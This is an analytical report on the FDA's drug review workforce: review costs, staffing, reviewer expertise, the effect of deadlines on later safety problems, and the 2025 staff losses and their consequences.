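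The multiplier is simply ten months divided by six. Of the 76 applications, 42 had priority review and 34 had standard review. If a standard review costs *x*, then:

(42 × 1.67*x*) + 34*x* = $290,420,610

Solving for *x* gives the $2.79 million, and multiplying that by 1.67 gives the cost of a priority review. The FDA notes that 2006 work by Ridley, Grabowski and Moe supports a multiplier between 1.48 and 2.35. The split between standard and priority review costs changes considerably within that range.

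| Assumed multiplier | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no extra cost) | $3.82 million | $3.82 million |
| 1.48 | $3.02 million | $4.47 million |
| 1.67 (the FDA's choice) | $2.79 million | $4.66 million |
| 2.35 | $2.19 million | $5.14 million |

The ratio of ten to six is a questionable basis for the split, because a shorter deadline raises the hours worked each month but not necessarily the total. The FDA says a priority review takes more intensive effort and more resources. That may be true, since hurried staff may duplicate work or need more help, but the calculation doesn't measure this. The ratio also leaves out the 60-day filing period for NMEs and BLAs. Including it would make the deadlines twelve and eight months and the multiplier 1.5.

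The average of $3.82 million is safer to use because it does not depend on the multiplier. The voucher figures are not evidence that shortening a review by 40 percent raises its cost by 67 percent.

### Other figures that can mislead

The FDA reports an "average total cost per FTE" of $227,401 for fiscal year 2024 and $236,465 for 2025. Despite the name, this seems to cover only pay and benefits. The program's payroll in fiscal year 2024 was $1,140 million, or about $227,900 for each of its 5,001 FTEs. Dividing the cost of an average review by the reported figure would therefore overstate the staff time, giving 16.8 FTEs instead of the 10.8 that total spending implies. A budget that used the figure to price new staff would be too low, because it would leave out their offices, computers and contracts.

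In the same report, the agency adds its averages for the two types of application to get a "total" of 10,771 hours. This is the average combined time for two applications, one of each type, not the average for a single application.

The fee a company pays with its application doesn't measure the cost of the review either. For fiscal year 2026, the fee is $4.68 million if the application needs clinical data, which happens to be close to the FDA's cost estimate for a priority review. The FDA sets the fee by dividing a fifth of the revenue it needs from the industry by the number of full fees it expects, about 66. The money goes into a common pool for the program.

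Costs for a single year can also be unusual. Citeline's *US FDA's New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike* reports that the voucher fee rose by 89 percent for fiscal year 2025. The fee was based on costs from 2023, when the FDA assessed far fewer new drugs but spent its second-highest total since 2009. Recorded hours on original applications also rose that year, by 27 percent. *More NME Reviews, Reduced Costs Combine To Lower US FDA Voucher Fee* (Gingery, 2025) attributes the fee's decrease for 2026 to more reviews and lower costs.

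The FDA published its fiscal year 2027 rates on July 30, 2026, with a slightly lower application fee of $4.60 million, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It has also announced the 2027 voucher fee, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. If the FDA followed its usual method, the voucher fee is based on costs from fiscal year 2025. Updating the $3.82 million average requires both the new total and the new number of applications.

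### Choosing a figure

If companies sent the FDA ten more NMEs a year, reviewing them would take about 78,000 hours, or 38 FTEs. If leave, training and administration took up a quarter of each reviewer's year, the FDA would need about 50 more people. Direct hours are the right basis for this estimate because the agency would need more reviewers but not a second legal office.

For budgeting, the full cost of those ten reviews is about $38 million, or $3.82 million each. This includes a share of existing overhead, so the FDA's spending might rise by less. The cost-based figure of 10.8 FTEs per review is also useful for budgeting, but using it to plan hiring would mean 108 reviewers for ten applications, which is far too many.

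If the increase lasted, the FDA would also have to oversee more trials and handle more supplements. In fiscal year 2024, all direct review work came to about 25,900 hours, or 12.5 FTEs, per original application. Ten more applications a year could eventually require about 125 FTEs of direct work, if they came with as many trials, meetings and supplements as today's applications do.

The ratio of 39 FTEs is relevant only for planning a whole agency with the FDA's duties, from advice on early trials to safety monitoring after approval. Even then, the ratio would depend heavily on the mix of products, since it is 31 for CDER and 83 for CBER.

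## How the reviewers' expertise compares with the companies'

A company nearly always knows its own drug better than the FDA reviewers who judge it. Its scientists have worked on the drug for years, while the reviewers divide their time among many products. Companies can also hire leading researchers as consultants. In the early 2000s, staff from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, sat in on meetings between the agency and companies. Their report, *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), describes such consultants asking questions that the reviewers could answer only by keeping up with the latest research.

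Reviewers have to decide whether the evidence supports what the company wants to claim. They don't have to invent the drug or run its trials, and the law requires the company to prove its case. Judging the evidence takes skill in statistics and medicine, but it depends just as much on seeing the original data.

### What companies submit and how reviewers check it

An application to the FDA contains results for individual patients as well as the company's summaries. Companies usually arrange these data in two standard formats. SDTM files hold the data collected during the trial, with separate tables for categories such as laboratory results and side effects. ADaM files hold data prepared for analysis, such as the number of days each patient took to recover. With both, a statistician can recalculate a result in the company's report and trace it back to individual patients' data.

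The company also sends its manufacturing records and its trial protocols, which set out how it planned to run and analyze each trial. Reviewers can read the case report forms too, where the doctors running a trial recorded each patient's condition.

Once a statistician has reproduced the company's main result, they check whether it holds under other reasonable choices, such as a different statistical test or a different way of handling data from patients who dropped out. A result that appears only under the company's choices is weak evidence. Reviewers once had to ask the company to run these analyses, but they could run more of them themselves after CDER began accepting electronic applications in 1999.

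Reanalysis can't detect every problem, because correct calculations on false data still give a false result. Inspectors therefore visit a sample of trial sites to verify the data. Patient-level data can help them choose which sites to visit.

### How reanalysis changed the label of a flu drug

In *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*, Mulinari and Davis (2017) compared two reviews of Relenza, a Glaxo Wellcome flu drug that reached the market in 1999. The FDA did one review, and Sweden's Medical Products Agency did the other, which the rest of the European Union relied on.

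Both agencies considered the same three main trials, which enrolled people with flu-like symptoms. Tests later showed that about three quarters of these people had flu. The table shows how much sooner the typical patient recovered on Relenza than on a placebo.

| Trial | Patients | Days saved, all patients | Days saved, patients with flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | 455 | 1.5 (p = 0.011) | 1.5 (p = 0.004) |
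| Europe | 356 | 2.5 (p < 0.001) | 2.5 (p < 0.001) |
| North America | 777 | 0.5 (p = 0.228) | 1.0 (p = 0.078) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The largest trial, which was also the most relevant to American patients, did not meet that threshold.

Glaxo argued that the North American result was less positive rather than negative. It listed other measures on which Relenza had done significantly better in that trial and offered to pool the three trials. Pooling would have given a significant benefit of 1.5 days in patients with flu and obscured the weak North American result.

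FDA statistician Michael Elashoff reran the North American analysis with other tests and outcome measures, and the apparent trend disappeared in most of these analyses. He also found that Relenza's effect differed between trials by more than chance would explain. One possible reason was that North American patients had used almost twice as much relief medication, such as paracetamol, as European patients. That could have eased symptoms in the placebo group and left less for the drug to improve.

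The medical reviewer, Barbara Styrt, gave little weight to Glaxo's list because, with so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance. FDA staff also read individual case report forms, which suggested that doctors differed in how they applied the definition of a "high-risk" patient. This was another reason not to combine the results.

The FDA refused to pool the trials, and its outside advisory committee voted 13 to 4 against approval. The agency approved Relenza anyway, partly because flu viruses might become resistant to the older drugs. But because of the reanalysis, the FDA told doctors on the American label that the North American result was not statistically significant and that the benefit varied between trials.

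In Sweden, an infectious disease specialist reviewed the clinical evidence. No statistician took part in the primary review, although one sat on the board that checked it, and the agency did not rerun the company's analyses. It sent Glaxo 42 questions. Two were about the North American trial, and the agency treated them as resolved even though Glaxo supplied no new data to explain the trial's result. The Swedish label said Relenza shortened illness by 1 to 2.5 days. From 2001 the European label also included a pooled analysis showing fewer flu complications, while the American label still says the trials showed no consistent difference.

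Later trials partly supported the FDA's caution. The first Swedish label suggested that Relenza worked especially well in elderly patients and in some with heart or lung disease. But in two of the three trials, heart patients on placebo had recovered sooner than those on Relenza. The claim was gone from the European label within months, and a later trial found no benefit in the elderly. Another trial found a benefit of 1.5 days in patients with chronic respiratory disease. The American label doesn't reflect that result, and Mulinari and Davis found no sign that Glaxo had submitted the trial to the FDA.

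This is only one case, and both Glaxo and the Swedish clinical assessor declined to be interviewed. Access to data does not explain the whole difference. European guidelines from 2001 also advised against pooling trials after the results were known, so the FDA was applying a shared standard more strictly.

### Europe's trial of patient-level data

European regulators can already ask for patient-level data. But the European Medicines Agency's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* says that companies normally send summaries, or listings of patients in PDF files, which are hard to analyze. In 2022 the agency, which coordinates drug assessment for the European Union, began a pilot in which companies volunteer the data in electronic form. Psarelli's *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials* explains that the pilot generally accepts files companies have prepared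 for other regulators, so companies may not need to prepare the data again to take part.

The pilot had covered five applications by December 2023. The European Medicines Agency's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that 83 percent of participants who answered a survey saw some added value in having the data, such as a better understanding of the evidence or fewer questions to the company. Five voluntary cases are a small basis for judging a whole system. Respondents thought the data most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute, so the agency suggested simple analyses for every application and deeper ones for a selected few.

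The pilot also showed that regulators needed more expertise in biostatistics, statistical programming and modeling how drugs act in the body. The European Medicines Agency has since called the pilot a success. Proposed legislation would make companies submit the data routinely, which would increase the need for people who can use it.

### What reviewers see that a company cannot

FDA reviewers see confidential files from many competing companies, including files on drugs that failed, while a company knows its own results and whatever its rivals publish. FDA staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the collected files could help them improve trial designs and recognize possible safety problems.

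A regulator can hold a unique collection of evidence but learn little from it beyond the application under review. CDER's reviewers had little time to use theirs for research. The center's program of small research grants for reviewers had about $250,000 a year and supported about 21 projects in fiscal year 2002, or roughly $12,000 each.

Reviewers also influence what evidence is collected, because they discuss trial designs with companies years before an application arrives. In one meeting, a company proposed extra toxicity tests on a sample of the patients in its trial, and FDA staff encouraged it to test all of them. If a reviewer had asked for this after the trial, getting the data might have required a new trial. Early agreement on the main outcome and the method of analysis also makes it harder for a company to pick the most favorable analysis once it has the results. In the inspector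 general's surveys, 94 percent of FDA respondents and 96 percent of companies said that contact at this stage contributed to an effective review.

Advisory committees give the FDA access to specialists it doesn't employ. Most members are independent scientists, and some committees also include representatives of patients, consumers or industry. The FDA doesn't have to follow their votes, but 78 percent of FDA respondents and 81 percent of companies found the committees helpful as a source of independent advice.

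Using outside experts also takes staff time. Several reviewers estimated that planning and holding a committee meeting took about two months, and they had to finish their own assessments earlier to prepare for it. Meetings on new drug applications fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001. Companies were submitting fewer applications, but FDA managers said the deadlines also discouraged meetings.

Publishing reviews lets outsiders check the reviewers' work. A 2007 law required the FDA to share the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs, according to the AI Now Institute. Mulinari and Davis could download the FDA's reviews of Relenza, but they had to request the Swedish ones under a public records law.

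### Pay, hiring and experience

The FDA competes with drug companies for the same specialists and usually pays less. In 2018 it reported that salaries in ten of its most important occupations were at least 20 percent below the private-sector average, according to GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022). The gap could be much larger for senior managers. When CDER had 600 vacancies, its director, Janet Woodcock, said it was hard to persuade people to accept "a couple hundred thousand dollar pay cut", according to Citeline's *Show Me The Money*.

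Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which lets the FDA set higher salaries for scientific, technical and professional staff who work on medical products. In January 2021 the top salary for non-executives in Washington was $172,500 on the ordinary federal scale and $235,553 under the act. Executives could earn up to $400,000. Even so, the FDA's analysis of 2019 data found that these salaries were below the market median for equivalent jobs, and the difference grew with seniority.

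The act also lets the agency recruit candidates directly and write its own job descriptions. The ordinary rules required pharmacologists to have a set number of academic credits in chemistry, so a candidate with a doctorate and relevant research could fail to qualify because they had taken too few chemistry courses as an undergraduate.

About four fifths of CDER's hires for the drug program in fiscal year 2024 came through this special authority, according to Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025). CDER once had more than 900 vacancies (RAPS, 2018). Eastern Research Group counted 334 in fiscal year 2024, but only in the programs for new drugs and biosimilars, which are close copies of approved biological products.

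Annual attrition at that time was 4.6 percent at CDER and 5.4 percent at CBER, which the consultants judged lower than in the drug industry. Low pay seems to have hindered recruitment more than retention, perhaps because staff who accept the salary also value the agency's mission. The attrition figures predate 2025, when CDER lost about a sixth of its staff by RAPS' count.

Replacing reviewers takes a long time. Staff members estimated that hiring usually took 5 to 18 months, and GAO cites a 2012 finding that new scientific staff needed one to three years to learn the job. If 5 percent of reviewers leave each year and both estimates hold, about 7 to 23 percent of posts will be empty or held by someone still learning the job at any given time. The share would be lower if many recruits had done similar work before.

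Richard Pazdur, a former head of CDER, said that the qualifications of the people who recently left the FDA mattered as well as their number, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*. Woodcock added that experienced leaders help an agency adopt new methods because they are more comfortable departing from established practice.

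### Reviewers who leave for industry

In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, physicians at Oregon Health and Science University, published a study in The BMJ of FDA reviewers' later careers. According to Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?*, they started from the cancer and blood drugs that the agency approved between 2006 and 2010, then searched its medical reviews from 2001 to 2010 for the reviewers' names. They traced the reviewers through LinkedIn, the research database PubMed and other public sources.

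KFF Health News and The Hospitalist reported that 26 of the 55 reviewers Bien and Prasad identified had left the FDA, and that 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for the industry. That is 58 percent of those who left, or 27 percent of the whole group. The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad couldn't find out where everyone went on to work.

Prasad argued in The Scientist's *Q&A* that the prospect of an industry job might make a reviewer more agreeable toward companies. The study found no impropriety. Knowing where reviewers later worked isn't enough to tell whether such prospects affected their reviews. That would require comparing the decisions of reviewers who left for companies with those of colleagues who reviewed similar drugs and stayed at the FDA.

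An older CDER analysis put the share going to private industry much lower, at 26 percent in fiscal year 2000 and 24 percent in 2001. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes these as shares of CDER's employees, but they must be shares of those who left, since only about 5.5 percent of reviewers left in 2001. The figures cover staff in every field, whereas Bien and Prasad studied one specialty and also counted people who took up consulting.

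The movement can also give companies a way to influence the agency. In 2024, The BMJ found that FDA ethics staff had told two officials leaving for Moderna how they could still lobby the agency indirectly. Both had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights "critical loophole" in the revolving door*. Many reviewers in the inspector general's study had moved the other way, joining the FDA from universities or industry.

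### What FDA staff and companies thought in 2003

The inspector general's study is more than twenty years old, but it is unusual in covering both reviewers' and companies' opinions of the quality of reviews. The inspector general surveyed all of CDER's reviewers and division directors, of whom 401 (about 47 percent) replied, and 119 companies that had won a drug approval between 1999 and 2001, of which 72 replied. The table shows the share of each group that expressed confidence in the FDA's decisions.

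| Subject of the decision | FDA respondents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 78% | 86% |
| Safety | 64% | 82% |
| Labeling | 70% | 81% |

The companies' answers are probably biased in the FDA's favor, because every company surveyed had recently had a drug approved. The FDA's own staff were less confident, especially about safety. Neither group's confidence shows that the decisions were right, and the inspector general did not examine the decisions' scientific merit.

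FDA staff had more complaints about workload. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said six months was too short for a priority review, and 25 percent said ten months was too short for a standard one. Of those who had worked at the agency for at least five years, 40 percent thought it had become harder to review applications in depth. Fifty-nine percent of all respondents had little time for professional development, although agency policy allowed up to a day a week for it.

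About a fifth of respondents also said there was little or no room for differing scientific opinions, and 18 percent had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations. But reviewers said in interviews that they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet deadlines.

The FDA planned to hire almost 300 more people for CDER over the five years after the survey, and reviewers now have about two months longer for a priority review of a new molecular entity. The survey is therefore better evidence of what happens under heavy workloads than of how reviewers see their work today.

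### What depends on staff numbers and what does not

Placing the burden of proof on companies gives reviewers power without adding staff. For Relenza's label, the FDA only had to conclude that Glaxo had not shown that the drug worked in Americans. If the law had required the agency to prove that the drug failed in Americans, it might have needed to run its own trial, which no plausible number of extra reviewers could have replaced.

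Reviewers' access to data also depends on the law and on practical arrangements. Even a large team of statisticians can't check a result if the company sends only summaries. Experts assessing an AI model similarly couldn't check a developer's results if it gave them too little access.

Standards reduce the work each check requires. In the 2003 survey, 90 percent of FDA respondents said they spent time reorganizing data in applications, and common formats can save much of that effort. Settling trial protocols in advance also prevents some disputes over which analysis to believe.

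Review teams need more staff to try more alternative analyses, read more patient records, prepare committee meetings and pursue disagreements. The mix of skills also matters. A second physician on the Swedish review of Relenza would probably have added less than a statistician with the patient-level data.

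## What happens when reviewers are short or deadlines shrink

FDA reviews became faster in the decades before 2000 as the agency added staff. But when CDER lost almost a fifth of its employees in fiscal year 2025, it still decided most applications on time, at least at first. The effect of time pressure on the quality of reviews is less certain. Researchers have found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, though an FDA economist and two coauthors dispute the statistics.

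### More staff and faster reviews

The 1992 user-fee law paid for more reviewers and introduced deadlines at the same time, so either change could explain why reviews then sped up. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, starting 15 years before the law. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from company fees.

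Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that higher federal funding had let the number of reviewers grow quickly for about five years before PDUFA took effect. The researchers it covers concluded that this long rise in staff, rather than any particular feature of the law, had shortened approval times. One of them, Mark Fendrick, said that anyone who wanted faster reviews should hire more people.

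The 2003 estimate describes a much smaller agency with a backlog. CDER had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). An extra reviewer shortens the wait when there is a backlog, but extra staff have less effect on speed once most reviews end on the goal date. CDER lost 1,093 employees in fiscal year 2025, and reviews did not lengthen by anywhere near the three years that the 2003 estimate would predict.

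Staff numbers also rose steadily from 1980 to 1998, so the estimate may include the effect of other gradual improvements, such as better-prepared applications. The 2012 study reduces this problem by controlling for the year of submission, the company and the deadlines. It covers 1,034 NMEs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. With 100 more staff at CDER, a drug's chance of approval in any given month was about 10 percent higher.

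### Deadlines and later safety problems

The 2012 study also found that deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. After the agency adopted a six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval had fallen to a twelfth of the peak. Reviews from before 1992 show no such peak.

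The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first, then 10 months for drugs submitted after 1997. The peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. This is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak, because it is hard to see why the drugs would otherwise have been ready two months sooner.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved near a deadline had more safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14 percent were withdrawn from the market or given a new "black box" warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.

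The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, then CDER's deputy director, pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Woodcock, then the center's director, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

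That July, Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The problem rate was 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. The corrected rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified warnings could change the result noticeably. The 88 drugs are 28 percent of the total, far from Throckmorton's "vast majority", which suggests that the two sides were using different dates or definitions.

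The 2012 study extended the analysis to 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. Companies stopped selling particular dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

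Difficult drugs may take longer to review. If so, more of them would reach the deadline, and they would have more problems later however carefully the FDA reviewed them. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for each drug's disease, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same use and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results.

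Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and accounting for those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his own agency's record, but others can check the paper's criticisms of the data and methods.

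A study of when drugs are approved during the year is consistent with Carpenter's work but doesn't rely on the FDA's deadlines. About 20 percent of drug approvals come in a surge before the December holidays, whereas an even spread would put 8 percent in each month. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found more adverse outcomes, including deaths, with drugs approved in such surges. They suggest that regulators try to finish pending applications before the end of the year and review them less strictly as a result. Another possible explanation is that staff put off difficult cases until the end of the year, making them more common in these surges. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li proposed spreading approvals more evenly or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review.

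If rushing does cause harm, it plausibly does so in the final weeks of a review, when the team settles the label and the plans for managing risks. Carpenter and colleagues found signs in advisory committee data that deadlines cut this work short. Psychiatric Times reported the 2008 study's argument that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added safety risk. None of these studies measured how many people worked on each drug, so they are better evidence about time pressure than about understaffing.

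### Why some review divisions seem much faster

Comparing CDER's divisions is another way to test whether staff numbers determine speed. *An FDA Report Card* (DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok, 2014), a paper for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, compared 12 divisions that approved 184 new products between 2004 and 2012. The median time to approval was nearly 600 days in the neurology division but less than 200 in the oncology and antiviral divisions.

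The two fastest divisions had relatively heavy workloads, while neurology, psychiatry and the cardiovascular and renal division had lighter ones. The researchers found no sign that the faster divisions had simpler drugs or worse safety records, and concluded that those divisions used their staff more productively. They estimated that if the other divisions closed half of their gap with oncology, developing a drug would cost $46 million less, a saving of $874 million a year across 19 drugs.

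A median of nearly 600 days is about twice the ten-month standard deadline, so it must include repeat reviews and the time companies took to answer the FDA's objections. A division that receives many weak applications will look slow on this measure even if its staff work quickly. GAO avoided this problem by comparing only first reviews. As described earlier, it found only small differences between most divisions after adjusting for the mix of applications.

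GAO studied later years, so the slow divisions may have improved by then. Some of the difference in productivity is probably real, since GAO still found the cancer divisions a little faster, but it is far smaller than 400 days. If most of the gap came from differences in the applications, the savings estimate is too high.

### The staff losses of 2025

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would cut about 10,000 jobs, including around 3,500 at the FDA. Other employees retired or left. The table shows the number of employees at the two centers, according to the FDA's *CDER & CBER Net Hiring Data*.

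| Date | CDER | CBER |
|---|---|---|
| Start of October 2022 | 5,482 | 1,236 |
| Start of October 2024 | 6,044 | 1,373 |
| End of March 2025 | 5,937 | 1,418 |
| End of June 2025 | 5,691 | 1,339 |
| End of September 2025 | 4,951 | 1,149 |
| End of December 2025 | 4,888 | 1,122 |

CDER shrank by 18 percent in fiscal year 2025, and CBER by 16 percent. CDER lost 1,219 people that year and hired 126, only 11 of them in the year's last six months. By December 2025 it had about 600 fewer employees than in October 2022, so the losses had exceeded two years of growth.

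The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Nathan Downing, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA matters, told Bilodeau that the shortage was unlikely to end soon. The figure counts vacancies across the whole agency, so it does not show how many drug reviewers the FDA currently has. A month earlier, RAPS reported that some staff feared a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

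The FDA also lacks a permanent head. Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026, and in December Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

### Why paid staff years rose while headcount fell

CDER's headcount fell by 18 percent in fiscal year 2025, but the drug program's staff total rose by 152 FTEs. CDER's part of that total fell by only about 1 percent.

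Headcount measures staffing on one day, whereas FTEs cover the whole year. About two thirds of CDER's net loss came in the last three months, too late to change the year's FTE total much. CDER averaged about 5,800 employees that year, based on headcounts at the start and end of each quarter, down 2 percent from about 5,900 the year before. CBER's average rose by 3 percent, although the center ended the year much smaller.

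Paid leave made the difference larger. Steven Grossman, who blogs about the FDA, said departures in the last quarter included people who had retired, lost their jobs or gone on leave earlier in the year (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). An employee on paid leave from April through September adds half an FTE to the total while doing no reviews.

Headquarters accounts for much of the program's increase, so the higher total doesn't mean that more people were reviewing drugs.

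The FTE figures for fiscal year 2026 should show the loss more clearly. If CDER kept about 4,900 employees all year, its average headcount was about 15 percent lower than in 2025. Grossman calculated that the two centers' remaining staff would have to be 20 percent more productive to do the same work as a year earlier. He thought that gain would take several years, if it were possible at all.

### How far reviews slowed

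The news site Endpoints examined all 53 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in 2025. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), a summary of that analysis by the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that only two drugs took more than 12 months after the agency accepted them for review. The FDA had extended the deadline in both cases to assess new data. More than 20 drugs took eight months or less.

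The analysis covers only approved drugs, so it would miss an overdue application still pending at the end of the year. The FDA also approved fewer novel drugs than in either of the two previous years. The drop alone is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the number of promising applications varies from year to year.

The FDA's record looks slightly worse for fiscal year 2025. The agency was meeting 8 of its 10 review goals for that year's applications, compared with all 10 for the previous year. Figures in its report to Congress show that it missed each of the other two goals because of a single late decision, on one of seven priority non-NME applications and one of six resubmitted supplements about effectiveness.

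The results were also preliminary because most of the standard reviews, which take longer, were still under way. By the end of September 2025 the FDA had decided only 4 of the year's 30 standard applications for NMEs and biological products, and 11 of its 61 standard non-NME applications.

The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found clearer signs of strain. In the second half of 2025, the FDA completed 78 percent of approvals, including supplements, on time, down from 85 to 90 percent in the past. RBC's analysts blamed short staffing. The FDA reports higher rates for both periods, so RBC must measure lateness differently, but the drop in its figures is still a warning sign.

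### Why the losses had little effect at first

Timing is the simplest explanation. Many of the drugs approved in 2025 had been under review since 2024, and some of that work was finished before the layoffs. A standard application for a new molecular entity submitted in October 2025 had a goal date of October 2026 for the FDA's decision. Approvals in 2025 therefore can't show how well the smaller staff would handle a full review.

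The layoffs may also have spared many reviewers. CDER employs people in communications, policy and management as well as medicine and statistics, and the headcount does not separate them. Losing support staff would take longer to affect reviews, although reviewers might have to take over some of their work. Experienced reviewers who were not laid off could still retire or resign.

A lighter workload does not explain the result. Companies filed 157 original applications in fiscal year 2025, up from 129 the year before. Manufacturing supplements that needed prior approval rose from 1,411 to 1,667, a third more than the average for the previous five years.

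Managers could have protected reviews by moving people from other work. The FDA says its performance goals leave out much of the program's work, including reviews of drugs in trials, labeling supplements, annual reports and safety monitoring after approval. Reviewing drugs in trials alone takes about twice as much staff time as reviewing original applications. Delays in that work might not affect the published results for years.

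The FDA was already missing some of its meeting deadlines before the staff losses. It met 25 of 32 goals for meetings and other procedures for fiscal year 2024, and was meeting 24 of 31 for 2025. Some targets rose between the two years, so these figures don't show a decline. The agency also completed five guidance documents and six public meetings or workshops promised under the user-fee agreement.

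However, these measures record whether the FDA responded on time, not whether its advice was useful. Bilodeau reported that drug developers were having more difficult interactions with the agency. If companies get poorer advice on their trials, the harm may appear only when they submit weaker applications.

There is no sign that staff did less work on each review. The average time spent on an NME or BLA rose by 131 hours in the latest three-year period. But two of those years came before the staff losses, so the average could hide a recent fall.

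### How the FDA forecasts the staff it needs

The FDA uses a forecast to decide whether to raise user fees to pay for more work. The FDA's fee notice for fiscal year 2026 describes four steps:

1. Statistical models predict how many applications, supplements, meetings and other items the agency will handle.
2. The FDA uses time records to convert these numbers into FTEs of direct review work, and compares the result with the staff it has.
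3. Managers consider whether the agency could use more money that year, and whether it needs the money for reviews. They can change the number of FTEs.
4. The FDA converts the remaining FTEs into dollars, including overhead.

The table gives a rough version of the first two steps, multiplying the predicted change in each kind of work by the average hours from fiscal year 2024.

| Work | FY 2024 | FY 2026 forecast | Change in FTEs |
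|---|---|---|---|
| Original applications | 127 | 140 | +37 |
| Drugs in trials | 11,888 | 12,862 | +62 |
| Meetings with companies | 4,951 | 4,854 | −2 |
| Supplements about effectiveness | 281 | 264 | −6 |
| Supplements about manufacturing | 3,296 | 3,443 | +5 |
| Supplements about labeling | 1,108 | 1,057 | −4 |
| Work after approval | 5,814 | 5,740 | −1 |

This comes to about 90 more FTEs, or 6 percent more direct review work than in 2024. The FDA's own models are more detailed and may have produced a different number. Most of the increase comes from drugs in trials, which a forecast based only on new applications would not count.

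The FDA nevertheless set the adjustment at zero, expecting ordinary fee income to cover any additional staff. The agency had run its models in the fall of 2024, before the layoffs, but published the notice in July 2025, when CDER was already shrinking.

An accurate forecast of the work therefore doesn't guarantee enough people to do it. The third step makes sense for setting fees, because companies should not pay for staff the agency can't hire. But it means the published adjustment can be zero in a year when reviewers are short, and a reader could mistake that zero for evidence that the agency has enough staff.

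The method also assumes that past hours are a good guide to future needs. If reviewers have been rushing, the forecast will underestimate how many are needed to do the work without rushing.

### Reviews in one to two months

Under Makary, the FDA's national priority voucher pilot aimed for decisions in one to two months, much faster than the usual priority process, on drugs that served one of five national priorities. Companies can sell the older priority review vouchers, whose fee shows what reviews cost, or use them for a different drug, but they can't do either with the new ones.

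According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the pilot let companies submit parts of an application early and have more contact with the FDA, and a council from several disciplines took part in the review. Early submission lets some of the review happen before the one- to two-month clock starts.

An average NME or BLA review takes 7,849 hours of work. Finishing one in two months would require about 23 people working on nothing else, and finishing in one month would require about 45, compared with about six for an ordinary priority review. Adding people also wouldn't speed up some tasks, because one specialist has to wait for another's findings or for the company's answers.

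Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*). At a public hearing in June 2026, companies suggested ways to improve the pilot, and several observers criticized it (RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*).

The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by November 2026, but none since Makary left in May. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency had quietly shelved the voucher pilot. The health department said the pilot was continuing.

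Fast decisions on these drugs would not show that the FDA could review every drug in two months. The agency chose the drugs and gave them extra attention, which may have taken staff away from other applications. It is also too early to judge their safety, since the drugs in Carpenter's studies often had years on the market for problems to appear.

### Hiring under the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032

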